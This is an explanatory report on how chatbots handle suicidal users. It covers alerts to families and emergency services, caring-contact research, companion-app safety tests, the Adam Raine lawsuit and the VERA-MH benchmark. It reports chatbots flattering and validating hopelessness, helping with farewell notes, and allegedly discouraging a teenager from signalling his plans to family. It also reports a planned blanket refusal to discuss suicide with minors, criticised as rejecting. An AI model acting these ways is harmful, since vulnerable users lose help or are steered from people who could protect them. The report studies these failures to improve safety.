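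Fewer than 2% of calls to the 988 Lifeline now involve emergency services, and more than half of those callers agree to it, according to the Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters*. In Drapeau's data, which cover nearly two million calls between late 2019 and 2023, counsellors sent emergency services 38,759 times. The caller agreed in 43% of these cases and did not in 42%. In the other 14%, responders couldn't find the person, and the records don't show whether they had agreed. So counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's agreement in about one call in 120.

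Centres also differ in how often they send emergency services. In 2007, one sent them after 0.5% of its calls and another after 8.5%. Their callers may have differed, but Drapeau points out that counsellors can also judge the same situation differently.

Counsellors are more likely to send help without the consent of the person at risk when somebody else makes the call. In mid-2021, they did so in 28% of such calls involving imminent risk, and sent help with consent in 16%. When people at imminent risk called for themselves, the two shares were about equal. A chatbot company that rang the emergency services would also be calling about somebody else, and it might not know their real name or address.

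None of these figures shows whether the people who received help were safer afterwards, or whether they would call again.

### What follows unwanted help

People who have recently left a psychiatric hospital are at very high risk of suicide. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Chung and colleagues found 484 suicides per 100,000 patients per year after discharge, and more than twice that rate in the first three months. But hospitals admit people because they are at risk, so we can't tell from these figures whether the stay helped or harmed them. Jordan and McNiel (2020) found that patients who had felt coerced into hospital were more likely to attempt suicide after they left, but those patients may also have been more unwell.

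*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) separates the effect of involuntary hospitalisation from the severity of the illness. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, chance largely determines which doctor evaluates a patient for involuntary hospitalisation, and some doctors hold patients more readily than others. Among patients whom some doctors would have held and others would have released, being held roughly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months, from about 1% to about 2%.

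This is the best evidence that involuntary care can do harm. Some of the overdoses may have been accidental, and the evidence applies only to borderline patients, whom some doctors would hold and others wouldn't. But many of the users a chatbot flagged would also be borderline, because it has so little information about them.

Involving the police adds other dangers. Calls to 911 about a mental health crisis often bring police officers, and *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* cites research in which these encounters led to arrests, injuries and shootings. Saltz and Leibowicz heard that this risk particularly concerns minority groups who already face more police violence. *The Problem with 988* (2024), by the transgender support organisation Trans Lifeline, calls for an end to all interventions without consent. A complete ban would also apply when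 someone has begun a suicide attempt and can no longer answer the counsellor.

Many people fear intervention even though it is rare. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that calling 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. In a study of 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist, 70% gave fear of practical consequences as a reason, mainly being put in hospital against their will (Blanchard and Farber, 2020). Some might have stayed silent anyway, but the possibility of unwanted help seems to discourage honesty even among people who never receive it.

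### Alerts to parents

OpenAI has sent alerts to parents with linked accounts since September 2025. Reviewers check each case first, as they do for trusted contacts. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms, because it thought this better than staying silent. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but that OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does.

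The alerts have sometimes been slow. Besides its tests on new accounts, the Youth AI Safety Institute spent weeks sending prompts from two linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds. On the first account, one alert came three hours after the first crisis-level message and another came three days after it. The institute tested the second account after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, and two alerts came within an hour of the institute testing the subjects they covered. Those alerts did not include the time of the conversation, which a parent would need to judge how urgent it was.

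Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes the second result sound worse than it was. All 450 prompts came from one account, and only 251 of them warranted crisis resources. The parent received one alert about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, and didn't need a separate alert for each of the 251 prompts. The three-day delay is more worrying, especially as the institute found that mental health apps made for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes.

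Meta began similar alerts in July 2026 for parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), staff review every conversation that the software flags and alert the parent if the teenager's intent is unclear. Schenck and AssembleDebug (2026) reported in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* that Google appeared to be building alerts for Gemini.

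Alerting a parent can also put a teenager in danger. One of the institute's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and told ChatGPT that he would kill her if it contacted him. A clinician making a safety plan could help her choose a teacher or an aunt to contact instead. ChatGPT lets a teenager link to only one parent or guardian, and its separate trusted contact feature is for adult users.

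### Police, and rules that require a human

OpenAI notifies the police of imminent and credible threats to other people, but when users are at risk of harming themselves, ChatGPT tells them to seek emergency help, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). In 2025 OpenAI said it was working out when to contact emergency services if it couldn't reach a teenager's parents. On its current help page, it tells parents to call emergency services themselves.

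Meta is building a way to contact emergency services when a conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests that an adult or teenager is at imminent risk of suicide. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025. Meta did not say how many of those people were in danger or what happened when help arrived. People may also tell a chatbot things they would not post, because they think nobody else will see them.

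The New York and California laws on companion chatbots don't require the company to alert anyone. China's internet regulator proposed going much further in December 2025, in draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation and the company would have to alert the user's guardian or emergency contact. The rules don't bind companies while they are drafts, and Saltz and Leibowicz still described them as proposals in February 2026.

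If a human did take over the conversation, an announcement like the one Zane Shamblin saw would at least be true. But the draft called for a takeover when a user mentioned suicide, which is far more common than immediate danger. A company might comply with such a rule by hiring thousands of poorly trained staff, or by making its chatbot avoid the subject.

### How many alerts would be false?

A worked example shows why alerts are difficult at this scale. It makes five assumptions about one week:

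- A chatbot has one billion users, about as many as ChatGPT.
- Of these, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. That makes 1.5 million people.
- Three percent of those 1.5 million, or 45,000 people, are in immediate danger. This is a guess, based on the roughly 3% of 988 calls in which counsellors judged the risk to be imminent.
- Software catches 90% of the people in immediate danger and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Both rates are invented.
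- Human reviewers then approve an alert for 90% of the real cases and 5% of the false ones. These rates are also invented.

| | In immediate danger | Not in immediate danger |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 45,000 | 999,955,000 |
| Flagged by software | 40,500 | About 1,000,000 |
| Alert sent after review | About 36,500 | About 50,000 |

About 96% of alerts would be false without reviewers, and 58% would be false with them. Even with reviewers, the company would miss about 8,500 people in immediate danger. If each review took ten minutes, it would need more than 4,300 full-time reviewers. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, doubted that OpenAI had hired enough people and asked how many conversations it reviews each day.

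The result depends heavily on the third assumption. If ten times as many users were in immediate danger, nearly nine in ten of the reviewed alerts would be correct. The company could act only when a user says an attempt has begun. It would then send far fewer false alerts but miss people who gave no such sign.

The harm of a false alert depends on who receives it. Many of the 50,000 would be unhappy and might not mind a friend asking how they were. Sending police to 50,000 homes a week would be dangerous and would take officers and ambulances away from other emergencies.

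### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in early 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote about her death in *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life*, a New York Times essay published that August. Months after Sophie died, Reiley learned that her daughter had confided for months in a ChatGPT persona called Harry, set up to act as a therapist. Sophie told it that she planned to kill herself, that she was hiding this from her human therapist, and that she did not intend to tell anyone.

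The chatbot, Harry, urged Reiley's daughter to seek professional help and suggested a safety plan. It also helped her revise a farewell note. Reiley asks whether the chatbot should have been able to report the danger to someone who could step in, as a human therapist might have done. She doesn't claim that it caused her daughter's death.

The case for an alert is strong here. Sophie had explicitly told the chatbot, and no one else, that she planned to die, and her family would have acted. About two months before her death, she told her parents that she was suicidal, but she made the crisis sound temporary. An alert might have shown them that it was more serious.

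But Sophie may have been open with Harry because it couldn't act on what she told it. Reiley herself suggests that her daughter may have kept her worst thoughts from her therapist for fear of being put in hospital. If Sophie had known that ChatGPT could alert her family, she might have hidden those thoughts from it as well. Then it could not have urged her to get help, and her family would have known no more than they did. Nobody can know whether she would have hidden them, and we can't tell from one case how many other users would stop confiding in a chatbot that could alert someone.

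### A contact chosen in advance

OpenAI's trusted contact feature, introduced more than a year after Sophie's death, avoids part of this problem by letting the user choose the contact. Ruth could name Denise, as she did on her safety plan, and leave out her brother. OpenAI advises users to talk to the contact first about what support might help, which is also good practice when making a safety plan. Denise would then know what an alert meant, and Ruth would have agreed to it when she was calmer.

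A user who chooses a contact in advance hasn't agreed to every alert. Ruth might be angry if Denise heard about a conversation Ruth had meant to keep private. She can remove Denise as her contact at any time, so she may stop all future alerts if one feels like a betrayal. The chatbot should therefore first help Ruth write to Denise herself, and the company should send its own alert only if she doesn't and the danger seems serious.

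Alerting emergency services needs a higher threshold, because a mistake can do more harm and Ruth has not chosen who will come. The crisis lines' last-resort rule is a reasonable starting point. It would be harder for a chatbot company to follow than for a crisis line, because the company's staff normally read the conversation afterwards and don't talk to the user.

A trusted contact can't replace an emergency service either. Denise may be asleep or at work when the message arrives, and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* warns that trusted contacts are not a crisis response system. The feature also doesn't help people who have nobody to name or who, like Sophie, have decided not to tell anyone.

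## Does it help or harm to keep talking with a suicidal user?

Sophie Rottenberg told a chatbot what she told nobody else, and for someone in that position the conversation may be the only help they get. Clinicians have good reasons to stay in contact with suicidal patients, but their best evidence is about short messages from people. A chatbot conversation can last for hours and resume every day for months.

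### Letters after a crisis

Therapists consider the working relationship very important, which is how much a patient trusts the therapist and agrees with them about the goals of treatment. In a 2017 review, Dunster-Page and colleagues found that patients with a better working relationship generally had fewer suicidal thoughts and harmed themselves less. But this may be partly because patients in less distress find it easier to trust a therapist.

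Caring contacts, brief supportive messages to people who have been through a crisis, are easier to test. The psychiatrist Jerome Motto began the first trial in San Francisco in 1969. *A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) describes 843 people who had been in hospital because they were depressed or suicidal and had then turned down treatment or dropped out within a month. The researchers randomly assigned 389 to receive letters and 454 to receive none.

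Each letter came from the researcher who had interviewed the patient in hospital for two to four hours. In a typical one, the researcher wrote "we hope things are going well for you" and added that a note back would be welcome. The researchers demanded nothing of patients, but if a patient wrote back, they answered in the next letter. Patients could get 24 letters over five years, monthly at first and every three months by the end.

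In the first two years, about 1.7% of the people in the letter group died by suicide, compared with 3.6% of the others, or roughly 7 deaths against 16. The difference was significant only on a one-tailed test, which can detect a benefit but not harm. It would not have been significant on the usual two-tailed test, though writers often cite it as proof that letters prevent suicide. After five years the figures were 3.9% and 4.6%, and by the fourteenth year the gap had disappeared.

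About a quarter of the patients in the letter group wrote back warmly. One called the sender "the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered" and concluded that the interest must be sincere.

Later trials have used postcards, e-mails and text messages. Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, in *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, combined six trials with 6,218 participants. They found fewer suicide attempts after a year but couldn't tell whether the messages had raised or lowered the number of deaths. Even large trials record few deaths. In *Caring E-mails for Military and Veteran Suicide Prevention* (2019), which recruited 1,318 psychiatric inpatients, 10 people in the e-mail group and 14 in the usual-care group died from any cause. Three of the deaths in the e-mail group were suicides. Jobes and Chalker describe a trial with mixed results overall, in which suicidal military personnel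 who got text messages made fewer attempts over a year.

In a broader meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) pooled 23 trials and found that brief help reduced the odds of another attempt by 28%. The trials covered short courses of therapy as well as phone calls and postcards. The paper gave no separate result for the calls and postcards, so it doesn't show that messages alone work. When the researchers adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing, the reduction shrank to 16% and was no longer significant, although they considered that adjustment unreliable.

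The largest study of caring letters did not find that they reduced suicide attempts. *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans* (Reger, Legler and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a programme that sent nine cards over a year to American veterans who had contacted a crisis line. Within 12 months, 7.7% of the veterans who were due to get cards attempted suicide, compared with 7.8% of callers who got none. The veterans with cards did start outpatient mental health care at a 19% higher rate. Only the signer of the cards, a clinician or another veteran, was randomised, and this made no difference. The callers without cards came largely from before the programme began, so changes during the pandemic may have hidden a benefit. MDedge's *What Effect Can a ‘Caring Message’ Intervention Have?* reports a further analysis of 186,514 callers, which also found more care but no fewer suicidal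 events.

The veterans had never met the people who signed their cards, but Motto's patients had spent hours with the people who wrote to them. If that explains the different results, a chatbot's message may be more like the veterans' cards.

### Why a letter is not a chat

A caring message expresses care, makes no demands and reminds the person where to find help, according to *Managed care updates of subscriber jail release to prompt community suicide prevention*, the protocol for a trial with people leaving jail. One of the protocol's sample messages is little more than "you matter to us".

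Such a message arrives without the recipient asking for it and takes a few seconds to read. A chatbot conversation normally starts only when the user writes, and each reply can prompt another message. Motto's patients received at most 24 letters in five years, while Ruth could exchange that many messages with a chatbot in one night. The trials are a reason to test a short check-in the next day, but they provide almost no evidence about long conversations.

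### What users say

Some users say a chatbot kept them alive. The social worker Stacey Freedenthal collects their accounts in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). One comes from a software engineer whose suicidal thoughts were so intense that she set an alarm every three minutes and tried to last until the next one. When she could no longer bear it, she showed ChatGPT her farewell note. ChatGPT answered her reasons for dying one by one, using what she had told it in earlier conversations, and she credits it with saving her life.

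In the same reply, ChatGPT called the note "beautifully written". A clinician rating the reply might well have marked that praise as dangerous, but the engineer found the reply as a whole helpful. Ratings can't fully predict how a particular person will take a reply, and her account can't show that the same words would be safe for someone else.

Surveys add numbers but have similar weaknesses. Freedenthal cites one in which 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. These appear to be the 30 people Maples and colleagues found in 2024 among 1,006 student users of the companion app Replika. In another survey, of almost 250 people with a mental health diagnosis who had confided in a general-purpose chatbot, two-thirds said it had improved their wellbeing and 2.9% said it had not. Surveys of users are less likely to include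 people who found a chatbot useless, because they tend to stop using it, and cannot include anyone who died after a chatbot failed them.

Reports of deaths are just as hard to interpret. By December 2025, Freedenthal had counted 11 suicides that news reports linked to chatbots. She points out that about 10% of Americans who die by suicide have seen a mental health professional in the previous week, so a death soon after a conversation does not by itself show that the helper did something wrong. Comparing the 11 deaths with the accounts of rescue can't show whether chatbots do more good than harm, because both kinds of case can go unreported.

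Following users over time would help. In 2025, Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI reported on 981 adults who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. By the end, those who spent more time on it were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't control how long people used it, so lonely people may have chatted more, and the study wasn't about suicidal users. Morrin (2026) proposes that users donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to their health records, which would come much closer to answering the question.

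### When sympathy turns into agreement

A chatbot that has learned to validate users may also validate a suicidal user's harmful beliefs about themselves. When Freedenthal asked ChatGPT how it might answer someone who felt worthless, unlovable and a burden, its example included the words "you must feel like such a burden".

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026) describes how this could build up in a depressed user. Suppose Ruth writes that she can't fix her problems, and the chatbot replies that anyone with her debts would feel hopeless. She feels understood and sees less reason to ring Denise. The next night she is lonelier and writes something bleaker, and the chatbot agrees again. A reviewer who read only one of these replies might think it was kind. Dohnány and colleagues propose a similar theory, in which a chatbot's habits and a user's biases reinforce each other while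 the user grows more isolated.

The later, peer-reviewed version of that work, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea with simulated users. Its method, SIM-VAIL, combined five vulnerabilities, including depression and psychosis, with six things a user might want, such as agreement with a belief or closeness to the chatbot. An AI model played each of the 30 resulting users three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 10.

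The ratings grew worse as conversations went on, rising fastest with users who had symptoms of mania or psychosis and more gradually with depressed users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 1.0, or 1.9 when OpenAI's model played the user and did the rating. GPT-5 came next at 3.0, and Grok 4 did worst. Companies have since replaced most of the nine models, and newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok.

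Conversation length alone does not explain the rise. The researchers had instructed the simulated users to provoke unsafe replies, so a chatbot probably faced more pressure at the eighth message than at the first. For the same reason, the University of Oxford warns against using the results to estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The ratings are also imprecise. When 27 clinicians rated some of the same exchanges, the correlation between two clinicians was only 0.41, slightly lower than the 0.49 between a clinician and the AI judge.

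In a further experiment, which gives better evidence about cause, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were also safer, by about 0.4 points on average, and the difference lasted for the five exchanges they followed. The improvement is small, but it suggests that a bad reply makes later ones worse and that companies should correct bad replies early.

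For Mpathic's tests of May 2026, fifty clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 exchanges long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest overall. GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm, but GeekWire reports that it did not always take the initiative. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of the company, told Axios that advice tends to get worse in longer conversations. Her claim comes from an interview, not from the published scores. AI companies pay Mpathic to help improve their models.

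### Companion apps

Companion apps are built for long conversations, and they did much worse than most general-purpose chatbots in tests run between May and July 2026. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* describes the tests, which Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran for Singapore's media regulator with the research group FAR.AI. They tested the public versions of six products, using three characters on Character.AI. An AI model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each. Each person had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts and one with a suicide plan. A second AI model checked the conversations for nine harmful behaviours, including agreeing with harmful beliefs, discouraging contact with other people and taking the place of professional care.

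| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances | Average instances per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 15 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 17 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 4 to 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1 |

The character that claimed to be a therapist was no safer than the one that played a bully. Replika produced harmful replies in most conversations, though some students credited it with stopping a suicide attempt. Both findings could be true, since an app might help a few users and harm others.

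Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still did badly. When the user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, GPT-5.5 improved, while the share of Grok's conversations with five or more harmful instances rose from 65% to 100%. The companion apps often listened without judging, but when users had suicidal thoughts and no plan, the apps offered crisis referrals only 5.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots.

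The exact numbers may be unreliable, because six experts approved the definitions of the harmful behaviours but did not check the AI judge's ratings of the conversations. Two of the six disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps when users had a plan, and the researchers then revised the definition. The judge, GPT-5.4, also came from the same company as GPT-5.5. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Character.AI and Claude.

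### Adam Raine's conversations

The longest conversations in the public record come from lawsuits. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to confide in it about his distress. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nobody stepped in and the conversations continued.

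Adam's parents acknowledge in their complaint that ChatGPT repeatedly gave him crisis resources. They allege that it also gave him information about methods, offered to help with a farewell note and presented itself as understanding him better than his family did. They also say Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to. If this is accurate, ChatGPT discouraged what may have been an attempt to get help from the people closest to him.

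His parents also say that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. That count is weak evidence of harm, because it would include any referrals to a suicide crisis line.

In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had referred Adam to help more than 100 times. It also said that Adam had told ChatGPT he had reached out to people around him and got no response. OpenAI said his parents had quoted the conversations selectively, but it gave the court the fuller transcripts under seal, so the public can't fully compare the two accounts.

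The two sides' main claims about the conversations could both be true. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still say something dangerous in between, which a count of referrals would not reveal. In OpenAI's own example of weakening safeguards, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that goes against those safeguards.

### Conversations that lead to other people

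The evidence favours continuing to talk if the chatbot keeps assessing the danger, helps the user towards a next step and brings in other people. Helpers did these things in the studies that favoured safety plans, and it did not take many hours. People in SPIRIT had just over two follow-up calls on average. The companion apps show that sympathetic listening achieves little without these steps. No trial has compared this kind of chatbot conversation with an open-ended one, so the evidence for it is indirect.

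When Ruth writes at two in the morning, the chatbot could ask whether she is in danger now and what has changed since yesterday. It could then help her put the bills away and write a message to Denise. If she comes back the next night, it could ask whether Denise replied. It can sympathise with how trapped she feels without agreeing that she is trapped. If she returns for a third night and still hasn't contacted anyone, the chatbot should ask what is stopping her, because its long conversations with her may be making it easier for her not to tell anyone else.

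This approach would limit repetition, but it needn't limit how long the conversation lasts. Someone trying to get through the next three minutes may need to keep writing until the urge eases or a friend arrives. Companies could test long conversations by checking whether later replies still include questions about safety and mentions of other people, and whether the model has begun to repeat the user's hopeless beliefs.

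### The case against any use by teenagers

Some experts advise vulnerable people against having these conversations at all. After testing chatbots in 2025, Common Sense Media advised teenagers not to use them for mental health support. It worried that teenagers who find a chatbot good at homework will trust it with problems it handles badly. The psychiatrist Allen Frances, whom Freedenthal quotes, argues that chatbots "should be contraindicated for suicidal patients" of any age, because their tendency to validate people can lead them to act on impulses.

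The advice is well supported for companion apps. Liao and colleagues counted an average of 10.6 harmful instances per conversation in the companion apps and 4.2 in the general-purpose chatbots when the simulated teenagers had suicidal thoughts but no plan. Even the lower figure is a reason not to recommend chatbots to teenagers as a source of care. A teenager who feels better after confiding in one may also put off telling an adult who could do more.

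But a company still has to decide how its chatbot should answer teenagers who write to it anyway. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with anyone under 18, even in fiction. Freedenthal objects that treating suicide as a forbidden subject encourages secrecy and can feel like rejection to someone who has just found the courage to mention it. A chatbot can follow the experts' advice and still talk with the teenager. It can ask whether they are in immediate danger, give a crisis line and help them decide which safe adult to tell that night and what to say first.

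## Can a safety plan be made without a clinician, or with a chatbot?

People can write a usable safety plan without a clinician, but in the trial that tested this most directly, suicidal thoughts decreased more among people who made their plan with someone else. No published trial has counted suicide attempts among people who made a plan with a chatbot. Researchers have mostly tested whether chatbots notice danger and refer the user to help, which is much easier to measure.

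### Planning alone

In a trial published in 2024, researchers randomly assigned 157 American military personnel and veterans to make either a crisis response plan or a self-guided safety plan before starting intensive therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. At the start, 51 of them were having suicidal thoughts. Over the following year, those thoughts eased faster and further in people with crisis response plans.

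The other 106 had no suicidal thoughts at the start. Later, four of those with crisis response plans (8.5%) and seven of those who had planned alone (11.9%) reported some, a difference that may well be due to chance. Both results concern suicidal thoughts, but clinician-led planning has had clearer effects on attempts than on thoughts.

The first result seems to conflict with Lohani and colleagues' finding that a form worked about as well as a plan written with a clinician. But a clinician still helped with the form, and the benefit seemed to come from telling the story of a recent crisis, which is how a crisis response plan normally begins. People who plan alone may therefore lose more by missing that conversation than by missing help with the writing.

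Teenagers can write plans alone too. *Electronic, Self-Guided Safety Plan in Adolescents*, which describes a research project called SAFER, reports that young people in early tests found an online plan "very helpful" and that nearly half used it within a month. The plans were about as good as those that adults make with clinicians, but that is a modest standard, since nearly half of the entries for coping alone in Donnelly's clinic plans were vague. It is still unclear whether any form of safety plan reduces suicidal behaviour in adolescents, so the project will compare self-guided planning with education about suicide.

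Some chatbot users can already plan this way, with the five-minute Koko tool that Claude's banner links to.

### Plans on a phone

Ruth is more likely to have her phone with her at two in the morning than a paper safety plan. The main trials of safety-planning apps test whether an app works better than paper for people who are already patients, so they can't show whether people can do without a clinician. Only four of the 20 studies in *Safety planning interventions to address suicidality in adults* took place online.

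*MYPLAN* (Andreasson, Krogh and colleagues, 2017) describes a Danish trial comparing a safety plan on an app with one on paper. Both groups also received their clinic's normal care. A 2024 conference abstract, also called *MYPLAN*, reports that the researchers wanted 546 participants but enrolled 365, and that only half of those enrolled answered the questionnaire at 12 months. At that point the researchers did not yet know which group had used the app, and no published result seems to have followed. Any result may be inconclusive because half of the answers are missing, and people who stop replying may be doing worse than those who continue.

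Melia, Francis and colleagues planned a smaller Irish trial of an app called SafePlan. Their protocol, *Using a Safety Planning Mobile App to Address Suicidality in Young People*, describes a pilot, which mainly tests whether a full trial would be practical. They expected to submit the results by April 2025, but these don't seem to have appeared either.

*Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults* compared young adults who had a safety plan with others who also had an app called STARS. At six months, two of the 29 people with only a plan reported suicidal behaviour, and none of the 28 with the app did. At four months, there had been two cases in the app group and one in the plan-only group. People opened the plan in the app about 15 times on average. Those who opened it more often had larger falls in suicidal thoughts, but this analysis covered only 26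 people and can't show that opening the plan caused the falls.

*Impact of Digital Safety Plan Activation on Subsequent Emergency Departments Visits* followed people for a year after they came to hospital with suicidal thoughts or after a suicide attempt. All had a safety plan on their phone, and those who activated it were half as likely to return. Participants chose whether to activate the plan, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Return visits are also an imperfect measure of success, because going to an emergency department can be the last step of a safety plan.

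The best trial of software in this area tested a therapy app rather than a safety plan. HealthDay's *suicide specific therapy app effectively cuts suicidal behavior in high risk inpatients* reports that researchers randomly assigned hospital patients to a control app or to twelve short sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy on a phone. The difference between the groups in time to a first suicide attempt fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Among the 170 patients who had attempted suicide before, the rate of attempts was 58% lower with the therapy app. The headline overstates the main result, but the trial shows that researchers can count suicide attempts when they test software.

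| Study | People | Main measure | Suicidal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military trial, 2024 | 157 | Suicidal thoughts | No result for attempts |
| SAFER, early tests | Not stated | Helpfulness and use | Not yet tested |
| MYPLAN | 365 | Suicidal thoughts at 12 months | No published result |
| SafePlan | 80 planned | Whether a full trial is practical | No published result |
| STARS | About 60 | Suicidal thoughts and use of the plan | No significant difference |
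| Digital plan after a hospital visit | 78 | Return visits | Only those that led to a visit |
| Therapy app | 266 | Time to first attempt | No significant difference overall |

### Plans made with peers

Someone who is not a clinician can also help to write the plan. *The Airman's Edge Project* describes how the US Air Force trains peer mentors to make crisis response plans with colleagues in acute distress, much as workplaces train ordinary staff in resuscitation. It cites as evidence the 76% reduction in suicide attempts in the Fort Carson trial, but social workers made the plans in that trial, so the figure doesn't show how effective peers with some training would be.

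The veterans' projects described earlier have also mostly reported how they adapted planning for peers. If plans made with peers prevented suicide attempts, that would suggest clinical training matters less than having another person there. A chatbot would still differ from a peer because it can't visit in person.

### What models have done with safety plans

Without specific instructions, language models tend to offer coping advice without building a safety plan. Goel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wei and colleagues, which found that models' coping suggestions lacked key parts of a safety plan. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025), which catalogues errors by medical chatbots, gives examples of similar omissions. In one, the model identified a patient's need for a suicide risk assessment but gave no coping strategies. In another, it advised a patient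 with recurrent depression without suggesting a safety plan. The catalogue doesn't measure how often such errors happen.

Models have also helped with safety planning without talking to anyone at risk. Donnelly and colleagues had three models score the plans they had collected from clinics, to give clinicians quick feedback. Llama 3 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4, and different steps of the plan needed different scoring systems. *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, a 2026 pilot study, tested a chatbot that professionals use to practise safety planning.

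A developer could put the same kind of scoring inside a chatbot, so that a vague entry such as "go for a walk" prompted another question. But the model might supply the missing detail itself. "Walk to the river with your favourite playlist" might score well because it looks specific, but it is useless if Ruth has no playlist and would never go out at that hour.

### How VERA-MH tests a chatbot

One of the more detailed public tests of how chatbots respond to suicidal users is VERA-MH, which the mental health company Spring Health developed with clinicians and suicide prevention experts. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe three steps:

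1. **Simulation.** A language model plays 100 invented users, each with an age, a history and a degree of openness about suicidal thoughts. Thirty are at high risk, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. Each one has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns. Early versions of these users wrote polished paragraphs and kept thanking the chatbot, so the developers told the model to write more like real people and to leave if the conversation stopped being useful.
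2. **Judging.** A second model reads each conversation and answers up to 35 short questions from a rubric that clinicians wrote. Most are yes-or-no questions about a particular fault, such as failing to give a crisis resource. The judge starts with the most serious faults in each category and moves on to the next category when it finds one.
3. **Rating.** The results go into a grid that shows how often the chatbot's behaviour was best practice, slightly flawed or potentially very harmful in each of five categories.

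The five categories are detecting possible risk, confirming it by asking, guiding the user to human care, holding a supportive conversation, and keeping to the limits of an AI. Belli and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and charted each model's ratings by category instead of giving it a total score. This makes the models harder to rank, but it lets developers see which faults to fix.

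Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared an earlier version of the AI judge with clinicians. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, and the AI judge agreed with their majority view at 0.81. The higher figure doesn't show that the judge is better than the clinicians, because the majority view of three people is more consistent than any one person's rating. When the researchers treated the judge as another rater, overall agreement was 0.76.

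These are good figures for such a difficult judgement, but they leave room for serious mistakes. When clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The judge missed between 15% and 23% of the ratings that the clinicians' majority had placed in the most harmful group, depending on which model did the judging. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, so it is unclear whether outsiders would agree as closely. The clinicians found the simulated users' writing only "somewhat realistic".

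The chatbots in that study were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Across all five categories, about 31% of the clinicians' ratings were best practice and 24% were potentially very harmful. By far the most common serious fault was failing to ask about suicidal thoughts or immediate safety, which accounted for 53% of the ratings on confirming risk. In the human care category, 15% of ratings were in the most harmful group because the chatbot didn't give a specific, valid 24-hour crisis service.

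### Does the test reward planning?

VERA-MH rewards several parts of a safety plan. For the best rating on human care, a chatbot should offer coping strategies, encourage contact with other people and professionals, and help with whatever stops the user from seeking care. If the danger is immediate, it should also encourage the user to be with someone and to put distance between themselves and anything they might use to harm themselves.

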